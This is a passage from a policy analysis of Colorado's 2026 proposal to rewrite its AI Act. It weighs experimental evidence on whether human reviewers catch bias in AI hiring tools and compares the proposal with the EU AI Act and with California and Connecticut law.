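| None | 49% |
| Moderately in favor of white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favor of nonwhite candidates | 25% |
| Only nonwhite candidates | 9% |

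The researchers had based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés, and participants copied it almost exactly. Even among people who rated the software's advice as poor, the share choosing mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when it recommended only nonwhite ones. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, similar to those used in workplace bias training. The test seemed to shift their choices by up to 13 percentage points, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

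The experiment was a hard test for reviewers. The participants weren't recruited as hiring professionals, and they had about a minute for each qualified résumé. Since the candidates were about equally good, following the software was a reasonable way to break a tie. But bias is hardest to catch in close calls, because either choice looks defensible on its own.

#### Professionals who knew about the bias

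Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023 for a European Commission experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at a task or repaid more money. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account or from a "fair" one that didn't. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

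The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one. They followed neither closely and often overrode the advice to suit their own preferences. Even so, the generic system's bias affected their decisions. Without AI, they had somewhat favored women, but with the generic system they discriminated against women and against Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

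The proposal's standard for meaningful human review requires reviewers to know about a tool's limitations and not default to its output. These professionals did both, and the tool still changed whom they chose. In interviews afterward, participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which matters when the employer's own decision is under review.

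#### Recruiters who did better than the software

The evidence from real recruiting at Jobindex is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 job openings between April 2023 and July 2025. For each, software recommended 100 candidates, and a recruiter could look through the list or skip it and search by hand. The researchers compared women's chances of being selected with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

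The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top choices, 0.81 for people recruiters contacted after skipping the list, and 0.85 for those they contacted after checking the list and then searching for more candidates. The gap narrowed as recruiters gave candidates more attention.

Recruiters decided when to check the list, so the openings in the two groups may have differed. The software's own ratio was slightly better, at 0.71, for the openings where recruiters checked the list, which suggests that part of the advantage came from the kind of job. The ratios also compare everyone in the database, qualified for a particular opening or not, and Jobindex didn't know who was hired.

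#### What a Colorado reviewer would face

In all three studies, people saw a recommendation before they decided. In Colorado, the review would come after a rejection, at the request of someone who thinks the company got it wrong. That should help the reviewer, who would have a specific complaint to look into and evidence beyond the score. Someone reviewing a single case would also have more time than a participant in the Washington experiment.

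But Danish recruiters did best when they looked for people the software had missed. A Colorado reviewer has only one file, and can't tell from it whether the tool advances 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another. The reviewer may also be the person who originally followed the tool's recommendation. Human review is therefore a reasonable way to catch errors in one person's file, such as a wrong income figure or someone else's eviction, but it is poorly suited to detecting a tool that slightly lowers the scores of a whole group.

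### Fixing the tool before it rejects anyone

The European experiment also shows what an early fix can achieve. The researchers made their fair system by removing gender and nationality from its inputs. With its advice, the difference in how professionals treated men and women disappeared, but Germans still tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians, whatever the software recommended. The change also lowered the system's accuracy in the hiring task from 91 to 85 percent. So prevention partly worked, on a small model that its makers fully controlled and wanted to fix. It's harder for a law to make a company want to find problems than to make it write an assessment.

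The earlier example shows roughly how much that matters. Because of the gap, 100 people in the second group lost their chance at an interview. Suppose a tenth of the 800 rejected members of that group ask for a review. If they are typical, ten of those 80 were rejected because of the gap, so even perfect reviewers would help only ten of the 100. An employer that found and closed the gap in advance would protect all 100. But if only one employer in ten made an honest assessment and acted on it, prevention would also protect an average of only ten people per employer.

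The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides need to prove. New York's experience makes it doubtful that most employers would check honestly without close supervision. The experiments make it even more doubtful that reviewers would be perfect, and fewer than one in ten people may request a review if they have no particular reason to suspect the tool. Prevention seems better for dealing with discrimination against a group, provided somebody enforces it, while notice and review are better for a mistake about one person, such as a file that lists somebody else's eviction.

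Human review can also come too late, especially when the state is the deployer. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch urge state leaders to ask whether an agency should use AI for a decision at all before asking how. A family that wrongly loses food assistance still needs food while it waits for a review. Their argument is about public agencies and is less pressing for a company whose rejected applicants can go to a competitor.

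The proposal dropped mandatory prevention without ensuring that anyone could detect a pattern of discrimination later. It could have required larger deployers, and developers with many customers, to count how many people their tools advanced and rejected, by group where applicants had volunteered that information, and to send the totals to the attorney general each year. That would cost much less than a full impact assessment. Gerchick and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, with a standard format and a central public collection. Missing data would still be a problem, as it was in New York, but the attorney general would at least have a chance of noticing disparities between groups.

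## Whether the proposal abandons the European risk-based model

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk tools to check them for bias before selling them. The March 2026 proposal would not require this of anyone, and several law firms thought Colorado was moving away from the European model. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), an article on the 2026 law, gives the opposite view. Whether the proposal abandons the European model depends partly on how closely the 2024 Act followed it. The 2024 Act shared the EU's "high-risk" label and some of its wording, but never required a bias check before sale.

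### What the EU requires of a high-risk system

Lawyers call the EU Act "risk-based" because a company's duties depend on how much harm a use could do. The Act bans a few uses, sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, requires companies to disclose that some other systems (such as chatbots) are AI, and leaves most software alone.

Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on what its developer intends it for. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces part of the EU's list of high-risk systems, which includes those "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission's *Employment* guide gives a job-matching and ranking tool as an example. The list also covers education, credit scores, life and health insurance, and decisions about who gets public benefits.

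Some of the EU's categories, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure, have no equivalent in the Colorado Act. Denver7's 2024 description of high-risk systems as running traffic systems and utilities fits the EU's act rather than Colorado's. The EU list has no category for private rentals, so a tenant-screening score would probably be high-risk there only if it counted as a credit score.

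Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants to employers in Germany. Once the high-risk duties apply, it will have to do the following before the first sale:

- set up a process for finding and reducing risks, which *Article 9* of the Act requires it to continue for the life of the tool
- check that its training data is relevant and representative, and look for biases and correct them
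- write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for employers
- design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee and override it
- make sure it is accurate, reliable and secure enough for its purpose
- complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the tool meets these requirements.

The last step is less strict than it sounds. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, developers of hiring, education and credit tools carry out the assessment themselves. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, although the Commission can extend that requirement. Civil society groups complained that the 2024 Colorado Act let companies declare their own systems fair, and the same complaint applies to much of the EU Act. But the EU Act at least requires developers to keep a technical file that regulators can inspect.

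The EU's requirements also extend beyond discrimination to unpredictable behavior, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attacks, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July. Mixing up two applicants with the same name, for example, would be an accuracy problem that the assessments in Colorado's 2024 Act could easily have missed.

Employers that buy the ranking software have lighter duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign its oversight to trained people with authority. They must also tell workers and applicants that they use it. If they have reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and notify the developer and the regulator.

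Some deployers also have to assess a tool's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use certain credit and insurance tools. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this assessment, though EU privacy law may require a similar one.

### What the 2024 Act shared with Europe

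The 2024 Act's definition of an AI system, which Byte Back quoted, is close to the EU's. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Both laws also divide duties between the companies that build a system and those that use it, and make an exception for a "narrow procedural task", a phrase that is still in the proposal. The 2024 Act's risk programs, training-data summaries and reports to the attorney general have rough equivalents in the EU Act.

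But a Colorado developer could have sold a tool without certifying that it met any standard. The developer would have owed a duty of care and had to document its testing, but the Act did not set accuracy requirements or require a person to oversee the tool in everyday use.

The 2024 Colorado Act required more of deployers than the EU AI Act does. Most deployers with at least fifty employees had to write an impact assessment every year, including private employers that would not need a fundamental rights assessment in Europe. The EU Act puts most of the checking on the company that builds the tool. Attorney General Weiser argued in 2025 that developers, if anyone, should do the impact assessments, which would have been closer to the European approach.

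Some of the 2024 Act's structure was closer to privacy law than to the EU Act. Rice and colleagues compared deployers to "controllers", the companies that decide how to use personal data, and developers to "processors", which handle it for them. They also pointed out that Senator Rodriguez had been a main sponsor of the Colorado Privacy Act.

### Retreat or refinement

Mayer Brown wrote that the proposal was closer to the rules on automated decisions in privacy laws than to the governance rules in laws like the EU AI Act. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* drew the same contrast and called the 2024 Act's duties "closer in spirit" to the EU's. Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the proposal a "near-total rewrite".

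Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) described the rules in the bill that followed as "designed to appease the tech industry". Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* quoted the privacy lawyer David Stauss as saying that the bill removed "many of the hallmarks" of the 2024 Act and gave people "limited rights in narrow circumstances". Rodriguez himself called the bill "not as comprehensive" and said, "I am not happy with that".

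PYMNTS based its more favorable article on an analysis of the 2026 law by the law firm Mintz. In Mintz's view, Colorado's law now covers more kinds of technology, and a company can't avoid it just by having a person review the output. Developers and deployers still have duties when a tool affects decisions about jobs, housing or credit. These points also apply to the proposal.

Other parts of the article are less reliable. PYMNTS reported that developers must identify "reasonably foreseeable uses" of their tools and that organizations must "assess potential harms". The draft by the Colorado AI Policy Working Group requires developers to describe only intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses, and it doesn't require anyone to assess harms.

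The two readings emphasize different parts of the text.

| Element | EU AI Act | 2024 Act | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope by use | Listed uses, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits | Consequential decisions in eight fields | Seven of those fields, with more exclusions |
| Advance assessment | By developers before sale, and by some deployers before first use | By most larger deployers, at least once a year | None |
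| Documentation | Technical file for regulators; instructions for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, testing and discrimination risks | Uses, data, and known limitations and risks |
| Transparency | Deployers inform the people affected | Direct notice before the decision | General notice or public posting |
| Individual redress | Explanation on request; other rights under privacy law | Principal reasons, correction and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction, and review if commercially reasonable |
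| Enforcement | National regulators and the EU's AI Office | Attorney general, with no cure period | Attorney general, with 90 days to cure most violations |

#### Where the proposal still resembles the EU Act

PYMNTS is right that the law still applies to nearly all the same high-stakes uses. The proposal also moves closer to the EU's focus on intended use, because a developer would have to provide documentation only if it had marketed, configured or sold its tool for consequential decisions. Under the 2024 Act, a system's high-risk status depended on how the deployer used it.

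The proposal's explanation requirement is also close to the EU's. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The proposal requires a description of the decision and the tool's role in it. Its delivery rules are better for the people affected, because the company must send the description within thirty days without being asked. Under Article 86, people have to request the explanation, and there is no deadline for providing it.

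The EU's AI Act doesn't give a rejected applicant a right to correct her data or have a person reconsider the decision. She has to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for those rights, and it guarantees human intervention only when a significant decision is based solely on automated processing. The AI Act does include a right to an explanation, but it applies only where the GDPR doesn't provide one, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, has explained. So Mayer Brown's contrast between privacy rules and AI governance accurately describes the two kinds of law, but Europe uses both.

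The proposal's definition of meaningful human review also has a European parallel. The EU requires people who oversee a tool to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the proposal requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision. The 2024 Act had no such standard. But the EU's overseers are supposed to monitor the tool in ordinary use, while Colorado's reviewer would get involved only if someone was rejected and asked for a review.

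#### Where it doesn't

The lawyers who described a shift away from Europe are right about advance assessment, and this difference matters more than the similarities because the other EU duties depend on the developer having looked for problems. For example, an employer can't follow a warning about bias if the developer never tested for it.

The EU also keeps better track of tools that developers consider exempt. If a developer decides that a tool on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk, it must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. This exception doesn't cover tools that profile people, so most résumé-ranking software wouldn't qualify. In Colorado, a company that decides its tool isn't covered wouldn't have to tell anyone. A similar register would have partly answered consumer groups' complaint that nobody outside a company can challenge that decision.

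Penalties also differ. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules, and its regulators can have a tool taken off the market. Colorado's maximum is $20,000 per violation. A landlord who failed to send 300 explanations could still owe up to $6 million, unless he fixed the problem within the cure period.

"Retreat" therefore describes the proposal better than "refinement". The working group kept the list of important decisions but dropped the requirement to look for problems before making those decisions. It's less accurate to say that Colorado abandoned the European model, because the 2024 Act adopted only part of that model. The impact assessments that the proposal removed were mostly the job of deployers, from whom the EU requires the least.

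### California and Connecticut

Colorado could have moved to privacy-style rules and kept advance assessment. California's privacy regulations require a business to assess the risks before using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone. The business must also notify people beforehand and, in some cases, let them opt out. The Colorado Privacy Act also requires assessments, although it doesn't cover job applicants or most small landlords.

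California's rules are narrower in another way, since they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's proposal would give people some rights even when a human also considered their cases.

Colorado modeled its 2024 Act on a bill by Connecticut Senator James Maroney that failed in his own state. Maroney also wrote the AI law that Connecticut's governor signed on May 27, 2026, according to LexBlog, less than two weeks after Polis signed Colorado's replacement. The Connecticut law's rules on employment decisions require disclosure but no risk assessments or internal governance, and the law doesn't address "algorithmic discrimination", according to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*.

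Maroney's approach to hiring software ended up close to Colorado's, even though the two states negotiated separately. Ogletree Deakins reported that Connecticut's law covers technology that makes an employment decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, the phrase Colorado's working group had just removed. Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce the notice requirements. As in Colorado's proposal, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software.

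Colorado's proposal covers far more decisions than Connecticut's employment rules, which don't help renters or borrowers. Connecticut's employers also have longer to prepare. They must start giving applicants detailed notices on October 1, 2027, according to Djuric (2026), in *Connecticut*. They may get sixty days to cure violations that occur by the end of 2027, according to Cohen and Wolf's *What Employers Should Know About Connecticut’s New AI Laws*.

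A rejected applicant's rights in Connecticut are less clear. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* lists explanations of adverse decisions, correction rights, and appeals with human review where "technically feasible". Holland & Knight's highlights mention only transparency and disclosure. If Moore & Van Allen is right, Connecticut kept the 2024 Colorado Act's standard for human review, which the working group replaced with the looser "commercially reasonable".

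### Europe's own postponement

Colorado's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from February 1, 2026, and the EU's from August 2, 2026, but both were postponed. The EU's amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, to December 2, 2027. AI systems in products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028.

The EU said it delayed because the technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explained that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish. Colorado's 2024 Act, by contrast, pointed companies to existing risk frameworks, and lawmakers delayed it because there was no agreement on what it should require.

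The delay doesn't cover the whole EU Act. Regulators received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, as planned. The July amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The National Law Review warned companies against treating them as a broad pause.

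One amendment now lets more companies use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data would work. Missing data on race was a major weakness of New York City's audits, so this could help. But only developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias.

#### An applicant in Denver and one in Berlin

Suppose the same software ranks two people too low for an interview in March 2027, one in Denver and one in Berlin. Under the 2026 law, the Denver employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and explain its role to the one it rejected. (The court order in the xAI case may keep the attorney general from punishing it if it doesn't.)

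In Berlin, the developer won't yet have to carry out a conformity assessment, and the employer won't yet have to assign anyone to oversee the tool. It's unclear whether the applicant will have the AI Act's right to an explanation. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which grants that right, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify them. She could still turn to the GDPR. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and she could argue that the same applies to her ranking.

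For eleven months, Colorado's AI-specific duties for hiring software will be in force while most of the EU's stricter ones are not. Some tools may escape the EU's duties for longer. If a developer puts a ranking tool on the market before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the tool to new customers without meeting the EU's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design. Developers update hiring software often, so how long a tool stays exempt depends on which updates count as significant.

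#### Whether the two are moving in the same direction

Colorado and the EU both decided that their original timetables were too demanding for companies. Duball connected Colorado's change to a broader shift since 2024, from firm safety measures toward letting the technology develop. The EU's postponement fits that description, but its treatment of the duties themselves does not. Colorado repealed the equivalent duties, whereas the EU said it was acting "without reducing the level of protection". AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, wrote in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amended EU Act keeps its risk-based approach.

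A delay can still come before a repeal. When Colorado lawmakers postponed the 2024 Act in August 2025, they too left every duty in place, then repealed most of them nine months later. Repeal would be harder in the EU, because the Parliament and member states would have to agree on a new law. But if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

If the EU keeps to its new dates, its rules could also help people in Colorado. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. A Denver company that sells the same ranking tool in Colorado and the EU would have to look for bias to satisfy the EU. Any bias it found would be a "known risk", which the proposal would require it to disclose to employers in Colorado. This wouldn't help with tools from developers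 that sell only in the US, and a test on German applicants might miss a bias against Black or Hispanic applicants in Denver.
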